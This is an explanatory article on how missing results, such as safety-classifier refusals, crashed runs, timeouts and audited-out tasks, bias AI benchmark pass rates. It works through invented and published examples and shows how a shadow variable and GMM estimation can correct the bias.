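# Correcting AI capability evaluations for unreported failures and refusals: shadow variables and GMM estimation

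## What does an unreported result do to a measured pass rate?

An AI capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or data to analyse. The pass rate is the share of tasks the model completes correctly. Developers publish pass rates when they release a new model, and buyers, researchers and regulators use them to judge what the model can do.

Some tasks end without a usable result because the model refuses, the testing software breaks, or someone leaves the result out of the published file. These gaps bias the pass rate little if passes and failures are equally likely to go missing. If failures go unreported more often than passes, the pass rate among the remaining results is too high, and testing on more tasks does not correct it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong,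 2026) gives the example of earnings surveys, where the outcome also affects whether it is reported, because people with very low and very high earnings are the least likely to report them. One remedy from statistics is to use a shadow variable, which is known for every task and predicts the outcome. Once the outcome and the task's other known features are given, the shadow variable must not help predict whether the result is missing. The generalized method of moments (GMM) can then use that variable to estimate the pass rate, by choosing parameters that make sample averages that should be zero as close to zero as possible.

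### The log and its variables

A measured pass rate is calculated from evaluation logs. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log contains the run's status, the summary metrics, and a record for each task with the input, the model's output, the target answer, the score and any error.

The statistical analysis needs only three quantities per task. The outcome Y is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. The reporting indicator R is 1 if the analyst has the model's own outcome and 0 if it is missing. The covariates X are facts known for every task, such as its subject or length. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) uses the same letters. Y has a value even when R is 0. For a refused task, Y is the outcome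 the model would have had if it had attempted the task. The reporting probability, P(R=1 | Y, X), is the chance that a result is reported given Y and X.

In an invented log of 1,000 tasks, 495 are reported as passes, 225 are reported as failures, and 280 have no result. Dropping the 280 gives a pass rate of 495/720, or 68.75%. Counting them as failures gives 49.5%, and counting them as passes gives 77.5%. In this example, the model would have passed 55 of the 280 and failed the other 225, so its true pass rate is 550/1,000, or 55%. Dropping the missing tasks overstates the pass rate by almost 14 points because the log includes 90% of the passes but only half of the failures.

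Evaluators commonly drop unreported results or count them as failures, and the same software sometimes does both. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error, and one unreadable verdict from the grading model. Inspect leaves the last two out of the denominator and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the third task had instead failed while the model was still working, and the evaluator had set Inspect to score whatever state the model had reached, a verdict of "incorrect" would make the accuracy 1/3. *Benchy* (2026) proposes a common benchmark format in which a failed run gets an empty score, to distinguish it from a wrong answer, but still counts as zero in the total.

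### What a refusal means depends on the question

A refusal is missing data if the evaluator wants to measure what the model could do if it attempted every task, but a failure if the evaluator wants to measure what a user of the safeguarded product receives.

These two quantities can differ for a single set of model weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Someone assessing how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards needs the first quantity, and a company deciding whether to subscribe to Fable needs the second.

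For the subscriber, a refusal is an observed failure rather than missing data, because they asked and got no answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a safety classifier declines returns a successful response with a stop reason of "refusal", and with no content if the classifier stepped in before any output. If all 280 blanks in the invented log were refusals, the product's pass rate would be exactly 49.5%, with no correction needed. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, also counts refusals, errors and missing items as wrong, on the grounds that a model should not be able to raise its score by declining the hard questions. That is a good reason in a licensing exam, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model would have answered.

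The product may also include a fallback, a second model that answers when the evaluated one refuses or is blocked. The user then receives the second model's answer, so the product's pass rate has to include it. For the capability question, the evaluated model's result is still missing (R = 0), even if the log shows a pass, because the score belongs to a different model. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, separates the score on answered tasks, the score with refusals counted as zero, and a simulated score in which a second model takes over the refused tasks.

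So the analyst has to construct R, and the score column alone may mislead. By default, Inspect passes a refused task on to scoring, where it typically gets a zero that UK AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". An optional setting turns refusals into errors instead, and errors normally drop out of the average. If the 280 blanks were refusals and the run continued past them, turning on this setting would move the headline figure from 49.5% to 68.75%. Neither figure is the 55% that answers the capability question. Some scorers do label a refusal as "no answer", but UK AISI explains that the default averaging over repeated attempts converts the label to zero before computing the metrics, so the analyst needs the individual records to recover R.

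### When the row itself is gone

A task with a missing outcome still appears in the log, with a blank score and perhaps an error message. If the row is deleted, a reader cannot tell that anyone attempted the task.

Both occur in ordinary use. When a task hits a software error, Inspect keeps its record but leaves it unscored. When the whole process crashes, for example because it runs out of memory, the log lacks any finished tasks that Inspect had not yet written to it. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a separate buffer from which the evaluator can restore these tasks, but the buffer lasts only three days. People can also change the count after a run. The commands in UK AISI's *inspect log* include one that excludes chosen tasks in a finished log from its metrics and another that scores them as empty attempts. The format proposed in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation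 results, has one record for a run's summary metrics and a companion record for individual outcomes. A reader who has only the summary percentage cannot tell which tasks it includes.

If someone had deleted the 280 rows from the invented log, the file would hold 720 tasks, all scored, with a pass rate of 68.75%. It would look complete, so the reader would not know how many results were missing and, without that number, could not say how wrong the 68.75% could be.

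A public task list fixes most of this. Matching the file against the list restores every deleted row as a task with R = 0. Huang and colleagues include this check in their analysis of refusals. Their validation fails if any task on the list has no match, so the denominator cannot shrink unnoticed. UK AISI describes a similar comparison when Inspect recovers a crashed log, using the task identifiers stored in the log. If an evaluation generates tasks as it runs, however, the log stores only the identifiers of the initial tasks. A task list also shows only which tasks exist, not how often anyone ran them, so an evaluator who ran the whole set five times and published the best run would pass the check.

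### Three kinds of missingness

Knowing which results are missing is not yet knowing why. Statisticians distinguish three cases by what the reporting probability depends on.

Results are missing completely at random when P(R=1 | Y, X) = P(R=1), meaning that neither the outcome nor any known feature of the task affects whether a result is reported. This could happen when a network outage wipes out whichever tasks are running. The reported results are then a random subset of all results, so dropping the missing ones makes the pass rate less precise but does not bias it. But assuming this of every technical fault is risky. UK AISI, in a warning about automatic retries, gives the example of an agent bug that only certain classes of input trigger.

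Results are missing at random when P(R=1 | Y, X) = P(R=1 | X). Researchers often misread the name, which is why Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) wrote *The difference between missing completely at random and missing at random*. Missing and observed results may differ systematically, as long as other observed variables account for the whole difference. For example, a safety classifier might block many virology tasks and few algebra tasks but, within each subject, be equally likely to block tasks the model would pass and tasks it would fail. The overall reported pass rate is then biased if the model is better at one subject than the other. Averaging the subjects' reported pass rates, weighted by each subject's share of the full task list, corrects this bias.

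In the remaining case, called nonignorable missingness or missing not at random, R depends on Y even after accounting for the observed data. The simplest example is a person who leaves failures out of a results table, which makes the reported pass rate too high. An agent that gets stuck and uses up its token allowance without producing a score has much the same effect. The reported rate can also be too low. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a response after partial output, so the decision to stop it may depend on what the model was writing. If a competent answer to a dangerous question triggers the classifier more often than a muddled one, passes go missing more often than failures.

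The term "nonignorable" goes back to 1976 work by the statistician Donald Rubin. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), missing at random in Rubin's sense is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the process that causes the gaps and still draw correct inferences. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) explains that Rubin's definition concerned the data set actually realised, while several later ones concern every data set the process might have produced. The definitions above are of the later type.

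Loose use of the term "not missing at random" causes more trouble in practice than this. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports losing 158 of 3,000 scores, all from three of its eight models, and concludes that the answers are "not missing at random". But the analyst knows which model produced each answer, so model identity belongs in X. The clustering by model rules out missing completely at random, but showing that the missingness is nonignorable would require evidence that it depends on the answers themselves.

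### Why more of the same data does not help

In general, the analyst cannot tell from the log which of the three cases applies. The invented example is enough to prove this. Below are two ways the 280 missing tasks could have turned out.

| | 55 missing tasks would pass | 192 missing tasks would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reported passes | 495 | 495 |
| Reported failures | 225 | 225 |
| Missing results | 280 | 280 |
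| True pass rate | 55.0% | 68.7% |
| Share of passes reported | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| Share of failures reported | 50.0% | 71.9% |

The analyst sees only the first three rows, which are identical in both worlds. Missingness is strongly nonignorable in the left-hand world, while in the right-hand world it is as close to missing completely at random as whole numbers of tasks allow. No test applied to this log can distinguish the two worlds, because it would get the same input and return the same answer in both. This is why Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls the assumption of missing at random non-refutable.

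The algebra behind the table is a single line:

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | R=1) × P(R=1) + P(Y=1 | R=0) × P(R=0)

In the example, the pass rate over all tasks is 0.6875 × 0.72 + m × 0.28, or 0.495 + 0.28m, where m is the pass rate among the missing tasks. Every number except m can be calculated from the log. Econometricians say that the pass rate is not identified, meaning that more than one value is consistent with the assumptions and the distribution of the observed data.

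Chen and colleagues write the same problem in terms of reporting probabilities, which will be more useful for a correction. Let a be the probability that a pass is reported and b the probability that a failure is reported. The true share of passes is then 0.495/a and the true share of failures is 0.225/b, so 0.495/a + 0.225/b = 1. This single equation has two unknowns and infinitely many solutions, including a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and a = b = 0.72.

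Setting m to 0 and then to 1 gives the worst-case bounds on the pass rate, 49.5% and 77.5%. Molinari traces this approach to the economist Charles Manski, whose 1989 example was a study of whether homeless people had found a home six months later, when interviewers could locate only some of them. Without further assumptions the bounds cannot be tighter, because every rate between them corresponds to some value of m. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the width of the range equals the share of results missing, here 28 points. Splitting the tasks by subject does not narrow it, because averaging the subjects' bounds gives the same overall range. A rival model with a fully reported pass rate of 40% on these tasks is still clearly worse, and one with 80% is better, but one with 60% could be either.

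A larger evaluation does not remove the bias or narrow the worst-case bounds. With 720 reported results, the usual 95% confidence interval around 68.75% runs from about 65.4% to 72.1%, which already excludes the true 55%. With a hundred times as many tasks and the same pattern of reporting, the interval would shrink to roughly 68.4% to 69.1%, a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and the worst-case bounds would still be 28 points apart. Molinari stresses that a problem of this kind improves only with a different and better type of data. That might mean fewer missing results or additional information about all 1,000 tasks, such as whether a second model passed them.

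## How large is the effect in published AI evaluations?

In published evaluations, the choice of how to treat missing results has changed scores by between 0.1 and almost 38 percentage points. The size of the change depends mostly on why the results are missing. Safety classifiers have blocked more than a third of the tasks in some benchmarks, while broken test environments usually remove a few percent. There is much less evidence that the missingness is nonignorable.

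### Refusals by safety classifiers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened prompts for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected evaluators. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and the evaluator could either retry it on the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. In Anthropic's own apps, including the coding agent Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have counted Opus's answers as Fable's.

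Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, turned the fallback on and published blended scores. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9, and about 8% of the tasks involved the fallback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the blended score was 53%, and 9% of the questions involved the fallback.

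Those two figures leave more doubt about Fable than the 9% suggests. Opus may have passed anywhere from none to all of the blocked questions, so Fable's own passes make up between 44% and 53% of the exam. Fable could also have passed any number of the blocked questions had it answered them, which gives worst-case bounds of 44% to 62% on its score. The extremes are unlikely, since each requires one Claude model to pass every blocked question and the other to fail every one. Knowing how many fallback answers were correct would halve the range from 18 points to 9. Small leads on the index are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a later version of the index had Claude Opus 5 at 61, Fable 5 with fallback at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

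Another testing company, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 with and without Opus 4.8 as a fallback for refused questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used the fallback because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives both sets of scores. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

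The lower GPQA score is also a poor measure of Fable's knowledge of science. The 37.6-point gap between the two scores must come from questions Opus answered, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable therefore answered at most 62.4% of the benchmark. It got 55.56% of the benchmark right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%. The worst-case bounds on its accuracy for the whole benchmark are 55.6%, if it would have missed every blocked question, and at least 93.2%, if it would have gotten them all right.

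According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. If a classifier blocks every biology question, it blocks passes and failures equally, so the results are missing at random given the subject and the missingness is ignorable. The usual correction still fails, because it averages the reported pass rates of the subjects and biology has none. A whole benchmark can go missing in the same way. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept ARC's private questions for 30 days. The decision was unrelated to how well Fable would have done, but it left no results from which to estimate a score.

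### A refusal rate that does not add up

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long professional tasks, such as parsing financial filings or rigging a 3D character for animation. On the public set of 152 tasks, the overall pass rate was 22.0% for Claude Code with Fable 5, 15.8% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8, and 24.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* divides the 22.0% into 22.8% on "untouched" tasks, which Fable completed alone, and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus. The article also reports that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which does not fit the other numbers. If s is the share of diverted tasks, then

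22.8 × (1 − s) + 17.6 × s = 22.0

and s is about 0.15. A share of 35% would have given a composite of 21.0%, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. The 35% may count something other than tasks, such as attempts or individual requests, but that is a guess.

The discrepancy changes the bounds on Fable's own pass rate for the full set, which are 19.3% to 34.7% if 15% of tasks were diverted and 14.8% to 49.8% if 35% were. GPT-5.5's 24.0% falls inside both ranges, so neither version shows which model is better on these tasks. The lower pass rate on diverted tasks also doesn't show that the classifiers picked out harder ones. Opus's 17.6% on those tasks is close to its 15.8% on the whole set, and 15% of the set is only about 23 tasks. Some of those tasks also contain work by both models, because the switch could happen partway through.

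### What the counts for Fable 5.1 allow

Vals AI published more detail when Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, this time using Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. For two benchmarks, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores and the number of tasks on which a fallback helped. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of tasks that an agent carries out from a command line. SRE Bench takes its name from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Multiplying each score by the total number of tasks in the benchmark gives the number of passes, and the rest of the table follows from those.

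| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks with fallback help | 23 | 195 |
| All passes | 227 | 60 |
| Passes by Fable 5.1 alone | 211 | 28 |
| Score with fallback | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score with fallback tasks as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score with fallback tasks dropped | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Worst-case bounds for Fable 5.1 | 79.0% to 87.6% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

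On Terminal-Bench, the choice of method changes the score by at most 7.5 points. A model with a fully reported score of 75% would be worse than Fable 5.1 on these tasks, whatever Fable 5.1's missing results were.

Fable scores 10.7%, 22.9% or 41.8% on SRE Bench, depending on whether runs with fallback help are counted as failures, counted with their actual results, or left out. The bounds on its score are very wide. Fable passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, while the runs with fallback help passed 32 of 195, or 16%. The classifiers may have diverted the harder tasks, or the fallback models may be worse at this work. These totals can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a fallback model's scores on individual tasks might still provide information about Fable's missing scores.

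### Two comparisons that reveal more

Anthropic, unusually, can run Fable 5's weights with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 scores 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 with fallback scores 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scores 82.7%. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on the same system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a refusal and fell back to Opus mid-run. That is well above the 23 in 267 (8.6%) that Vals AI found for Fable 5.1, although the model version and test set-up differed.

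If Mythos and Fable did equally well on the trials without a refusal, the whole 3.7-point gap comes from the other 20.9% of trials. On those, the pass rate of Fable with its fallback would be about 18 points lower than that of Mythos. The blended score would then understate what the underlying model can do.

The comparison does not show whether the refusals depended on the outcome. To find out, an analyst would first need Fable's pass rate on the trials without a refusal. If that rate were above 88.0%, the model would have been less likely to pass the refused trials, and dropping them would bias the score upwards. Even then, the missingness would be nonignorable only if the difference remained among tasks of the same kind.

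The second comparison comes from the company Mercor, which tested Fable 5 before and after Anthropic temporarily withdrew it. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points, on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. Anthropic later brought the model back with an additional cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent the flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported a new score of 54.8%.

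Almost the whole loss was in debugging tasks, where scores fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. In the benchmark's other category, building and connecting systems, scores fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional services work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks instead of 246. If Mercor is right that the classifier caused the drop, blocking depends heavily on the type of task, and an analyst can record task type in X. The totals do not show whether, among debugging tasks, the classifier was more likely to block those Fable would have passed than those it would have failed.

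### Broken environments and time limits

Technical exclusions are usually much smaller. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 coding tasks drawn from real GitHub issues, some of which do not run reliably on every evaluator's machines. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI lists typical causes, such as tests that need network access and software versions that conflict with a task's requirements. Epoch AI uses 484 of the tasks, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later models.

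OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5, or about 357 passes out of 477 tasks. Counting the 23 excluded tasks as failures would lower the score to 71.5%, and counting them as passes would raise it to 76.1%. The reported score is closer to the upper of these worst-case bounds.

Epoch makes the same kind of calculation for the 16 tasks it excluded. A model that passed everything else and failed all 16 would lose 3.2 points on the full benchmark. Epoch expects a far smaller effect, because at least one run in an earlier version of the public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16. It also checked GPT-5 Mini, whose results on all 500 tasks were available. Leaving out the 16 would change that model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%, which implies that it solved about 10 of them, roughly its usual rate.

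Dropping these tasks was therefore harmless for GPT-5 Mini. Exclusion is also less likely to depend on the outcome because Epoch removes a task for every model when the task does not run properly. Comparing models from different developers is a little less safe because each developer drew up its own list.

Time limits are more likely to remove failures. Many evaluators would have no score for a run that timed out, but in *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun and colleagues stopped runs at five hours and scored whatever files the agent had produced. The 3.8% of runs that reached the limit had a mean score of 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest.

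Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the gap. But it remains when Sun and colleagues split the tasks by difficulty:

| Difficulty tier | Mean score of runs that ended earlier | Mean score of runs that reached the limit | Share of runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 48.6 | 39.2 | 3.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 25.9 | 17.7 | 3.2% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 7.0 | 1.3 | 6.4% |

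The runs that reached the limit also scored lower in all twelve agent programs that had such runs. If an evaluator had discarded them and recorded only the tier or the program, the missingness would have been nonignorable. Finer differences between tasks might account for some of the gap, but this is the clearest measured example among the cases here. Discarding the runs would have raised the mean only from about 32.7 to 33.2, because so few runs reached the limit.

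### Tasks removed after an audit

Evaluators sometimes remove faulty tasks, which can change scores substantially. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to look for unclear instructions, broken environments and unfair tests. It found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Removing the problematic tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. A 9.9% rise would take a score of 70% to about 77% if the change is relative, or about 80% if it is in percentage points.

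A score can rise after an audit even if the old score was unbiased. If a task has no correct solution, failing it is little evidence about a model's ability, so an evaluator has good reason to remove it, though doing so changes what the benchmark measures. The risk is that an audit also removes sound tasks that models happen to fail. Wang and colleagues checked their audit of Terminal-Bench 2 against independent repairs by the benchmark's maintainers. The repairs matched 58.3% of the audit's findings under a strict standard and 70.8% under a looser one. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the maintainers had not fixed everything.

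What the auditor looked at also matters. Wang and colleagues' agent has one mode that reads only a task's definition and another that also reads recorded attempts and test results. Only the second mode shows the agent which tasks a particular model failed. If the agent then flags those tasks more readily than equally sound tasks the model passed, the decision to exclude a task depends on Y.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, raises this possibility. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a filter that examined model attempts and failure traces and flagged 286 of 731 tasks for review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 as broken. Software engineers working separately identified 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

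Models must pass many of these broken tasks. The best score OpenAI cites on this benchmark is 80.3%, so the model failed 19.7% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests did accept incomplete work. Dropping the broken tasks could lower the score to about 72%, if the model passed all of them, or raise it to 100%, if all its failures were on broken tasks. The audit is a reason to suspect outcome-dependent exclusion, but it does not measure it.

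### Results that developers choose not to publish

Developers can also withhold whole models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) starts from a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that ranks models in head-to-head contests, then released the best. The top scorer in such a search is partly lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability.

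Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model on the invented benchmark of 1,000 tasks. Every variant has a true pass rate of 55%, and every result is reported. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 27 would score about 58% on average, 3 points too high. Variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks, which reduces the inflation. If their scores had a correlation of 0.56, one of the values Yang and Chen use for illustration, the best score would be about 2 points too high.

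Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer has hidden or how correlated they are. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each assumed minimum correlation, how many variants a developer could have tested before a published lead over a rival stopped being statistically convincing. They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 of the pairs, the lead was too small to be convincing even with no hidden variants. The third-ranked model's lead was one of the exceptions, but it would no longer be convincing if the developer had tested three or more variants.

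This kind of selection depends on results, since the developer publishes the variant with the highest score, but it applies to whole models rather than individual tasks. The published variant can have a result for every task. R is then 1 throughout, and a correction for missing tasks changes nothing.

There is little firm evidence that evaluators deliberately delete individual failures from otherwise complete results files. Neither the audits nor the study of hidden variants documents a case, so the reporting rates in the invented log are an illustration rather than an estimate of how evaluators behave. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because such deletions are hard to detect.

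## How does a shadow variable recover the missing results?

In the invented log, 280 of the 1,000 results are missing, so the true pass rate could be anywhere from 49.5% to 77.5%. Suppose a second model, the reference model, attempted all 1,000 tasks and the analyst has all its results. It passed 72.7% of the tasks the evaluated model was reported to pass, 22.2% of those it was reported to fail and 32.1% of those with no result. The missing tasks therefore look much more like the reported failures than the reported passes.

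A little algebra turns this comparison into an estimate. If the reference model's pass rates were also 72.7% on the missing passes and 22.2% on the missing failures, then the share m of passes among the missing tasks must satisfy

0.727 × m + 0.222 × (1 − m) = 0.321

The solution is about 0.196, or 55 of the 280 tasks. Adding them to the 495 reported passes gives the true pass rate of 55%. The reference model's result is a shadow variable, and this correction depends on whether the assumption above is true.

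### The conditions

Let Z be 1 if the reference model passes a task and 0 if it fails. The analyst must know Z for every task. Miao and colleagues add two conditions, exclusion and relevance.

Exclusion means that Z is independent of R given Y and X, or Z ⊥ R | (Y, X). For example, among the virology tasks that the evaluated model would fail, those the reference model passed must be just as likely to have a reported result as those it failed. Z and R can still be related overall. In the invented log, 82% of the tasks the reference model passed have a reported result, against 62% of the tasks it failed. This gap is compatible with exclusion because the evaluated model passes a larger share of the first group, and passes are more likely to be reported.

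Relevance is how strongly Z predicts Y beyond the covariates X, and it must not be zero. Two models might pass the same tasks only because both are good at algebra and bad at virology. If X already records each task's subject, the reference model's result Z adds no information about Y.

For a pass-or-fail outcome, any relevance of Z to Y is enough in principle. Finer scores need a stronger condition, completeness, which means Z varies enough with Y to leave only one possible reporting probability for each score. Every outcome must also have some chance of being reported, an assumption made in *A New Instrumental Method for Dealing with Endogenous Selection* (d'Haultfoeuille, 2008). If a developer deleted every failure, there would be no reported failures to compare the missing tasks with.

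Older papers often call a shadow variable a "nonresponse instrument" or just an "instrument", and *A goodness-of-fit test for the logistic propensity score model* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still calls it an "instrumental variable". Many other papers use the same words for a missingness instrument, which changes the chance of reporting but is unrelated to the outcome. Specialists also classify papers differently. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2014 paper by Wang, Shao and Kim under instrumental variables rather than shadow variables, while *A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism* (Zhao and Ma, 2019) cites it as a source for the shadow variable approach. It is therefore better to check which independence a paper assumes than to rely on the label.

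### The Connecticut study

The standard example comes from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. The outcome was whether a child's teacher reported borderline or clinical psychopathology. Of the 2,486 children, 1,061 (42.7%) had no teacher's report. According to Cheng and colleagues, teachers may have been more willing to report on children who seemed clearly normal or clearly abnormal, which would make the missingness nonignorable.

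Miao and colleagues argue that the parent's report, which was available for every child, is a valid shadow variable. Parent and teacher were judging the same child, so their reports should be related. Once the teacher's own view of the child is taken into account, the teacher's decision to return the form is unlikely to depend on the parent's answer. That assumption could fail if, for example, worried parents pressed teachers to fill in the form.

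Analysts have used two different shadow variables for these data. *DNA-SE* (2024), which estimates such models with neural networks, uses the parent's report. Zhao and Ma use whether a father figure lives in the household. They say they are following *Using auxiliary data for parameter estimation with non-ignorably missing outcomes* (Ibrahim, Lipsitz and Horton, 2001), which dropped that variable from its model of the missingness after finding that it made no difference there. But *Verifiable identification condition for nonignorable nonresponse data with categorical instrumental variables* (Beppu and Morikawa, 2023) describes the 2001 paper as using the parent's report. Each choice needs its own argument for exclusion.

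A shadow variable can also be an earlier measurement of the missing quantity. In a Chinese household survey that Miao and colleagues analyse, 587 of 3,126 householders did not know the current price of their home. The shadow variable is the original price, which most owners remember. It helps predict the current price, but the researchers expect it to be unrelated to whether the owner knows that price, apart from its link to the current price itself.

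### The identifying equation

Here is the invented log again, split by the reference model's result.

| | Reference model passed (Z = 1) | Reference model failed (Z = 0) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported passes | 360 | 135 | 495 |
| Reported failures | 50 | 175 | 225 |
| Missing results | 90 | 190 | 280 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The unknowns are easiest to handle as ratios. Define

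w(y) = 1/P(R=1 | Y=y) − 1

The ratio w(y) is the number of missing results with outcome y for each reported result with that outcome. If 90% of passes are reported, w(1) is 1/9, or one missing pass for every nine reported.

The missing tasks in each column are a mixture of missing passes and missing failures:

P(R=0, Z=z) = P(R=0, Y=1, Z=z) + P(R=0, Y=0, Z=z)

The log gives the left-hand side but neither term on the right. Each of those terms equals the matching reported share, P(R=1, Y=y, Z=z), multiplied by the number of missing results per reported one. Without further assumptions, that number could be different in each column, so there would be four unknowns and only two equations. Exclusion removes two of the unknowns. If reporting does not depend on Z once Y is known, the same w(y) applies in both columns, and for each value z

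Σ P(R=1, Y=y, Z=z) × w(y) = P(R=0, Z=z)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Chen and colleagues derive the equation in this form. When there are covariates, it holds separately for each value of X.

Multiplying through by 1,000 gives the equations for the invented log:

360 × w(1) + 50 × w(0) = 90

135 × w(1) + 175 × w(0) = 190

Multiplying the top equation by 3.5 and subtracting the bottom one leaves 1,125 × w(1) = 125, so w(1) = 1/9. Putting this back into either equation gives w(0) = 1. The reporting probability is therefore 1/(1 + 1/9), or 90%, for passes and 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, for failures. The missing tasks contain 495 × 1/9 = 55 passes and 225 × 1 = 225 failures. The pass rate across all tasks is therefore (495 + 55)/1,000, or 55%.

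Without Z, the analyst would have only the sum of the two equations, 495 × w(1) + 225 × w(0) = 280, which is not enough to solve for both w(1) and w(0).

d'Haultfoeuille writes the same condition in terms of weights. Each reported pass stands for 1/0.9 tasks and each reported failure for 1/0.5, and with the correct weights the reported results in each column add up to the column's total. For Z = 1, 360/0.9 + 50/0.5 = 500. The counts here are exact by construction, while those in a real log contain sampling error, which GMM has to deal with.

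### Why Z is not an ordinary covariate

An analyst who instead treated Z like the subject of a task, and averaged the reported pass rates of the two columns, would still overestimate the pass rate by almost 11 points. The reported pass rate is 360/410, or 87.8%, where the reference model passed and 135/310, or 43.5%, where it failed. Each column has 500 tasks, so the two rates have equal weight and their average is 65.7%, only three points below the uncorrected 68.75%.

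The error comes from assuming that missing and reported tasks with the same Z have the same pass rate. This assumption is Y ⊥ R | Z, whereas the exclusion condition is Z ⊥ R | Y.

| | Missing tasks | Passes if Z is a covariate | Passes if Z is a shadow variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model passed | 90 | 79 | 40 |
| Reference model failed | 190 | 83 | 15 |
| All | 280 | 162 | 55 |

Adjusting for Z as a covariate accounts for the missing tasks including more of those the reference model failed, but not for the evaluated model's failures going missing more often than its passes within each column.

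Both assumptions fit the log perfectly, so we can't tell from these 1,000 rows which answer is right. If all four combinations of Y and Z occur, both assumptions can be true only if reporting is unrelated to both Y and Z. The two columns would then have the same reporting rate. The actual rates are 82% and 62%, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

Choosing between them requires knowing how the results went missing. If a developer left out tasks because its own model failed them, exclusion is the natural assumption. If it left out tasks because a rival model failed them, without looking at its own results, the covariate adjustment is right and the shadow variable calculation is wrong. Chen and colleagues think exclusion is more plausible when an analyst applies the same measuring tool to every case afterwards. This is reasonable for a reference model run on the full task list, but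 whether real evaluation logs satisfy exclusion needs closer examination.

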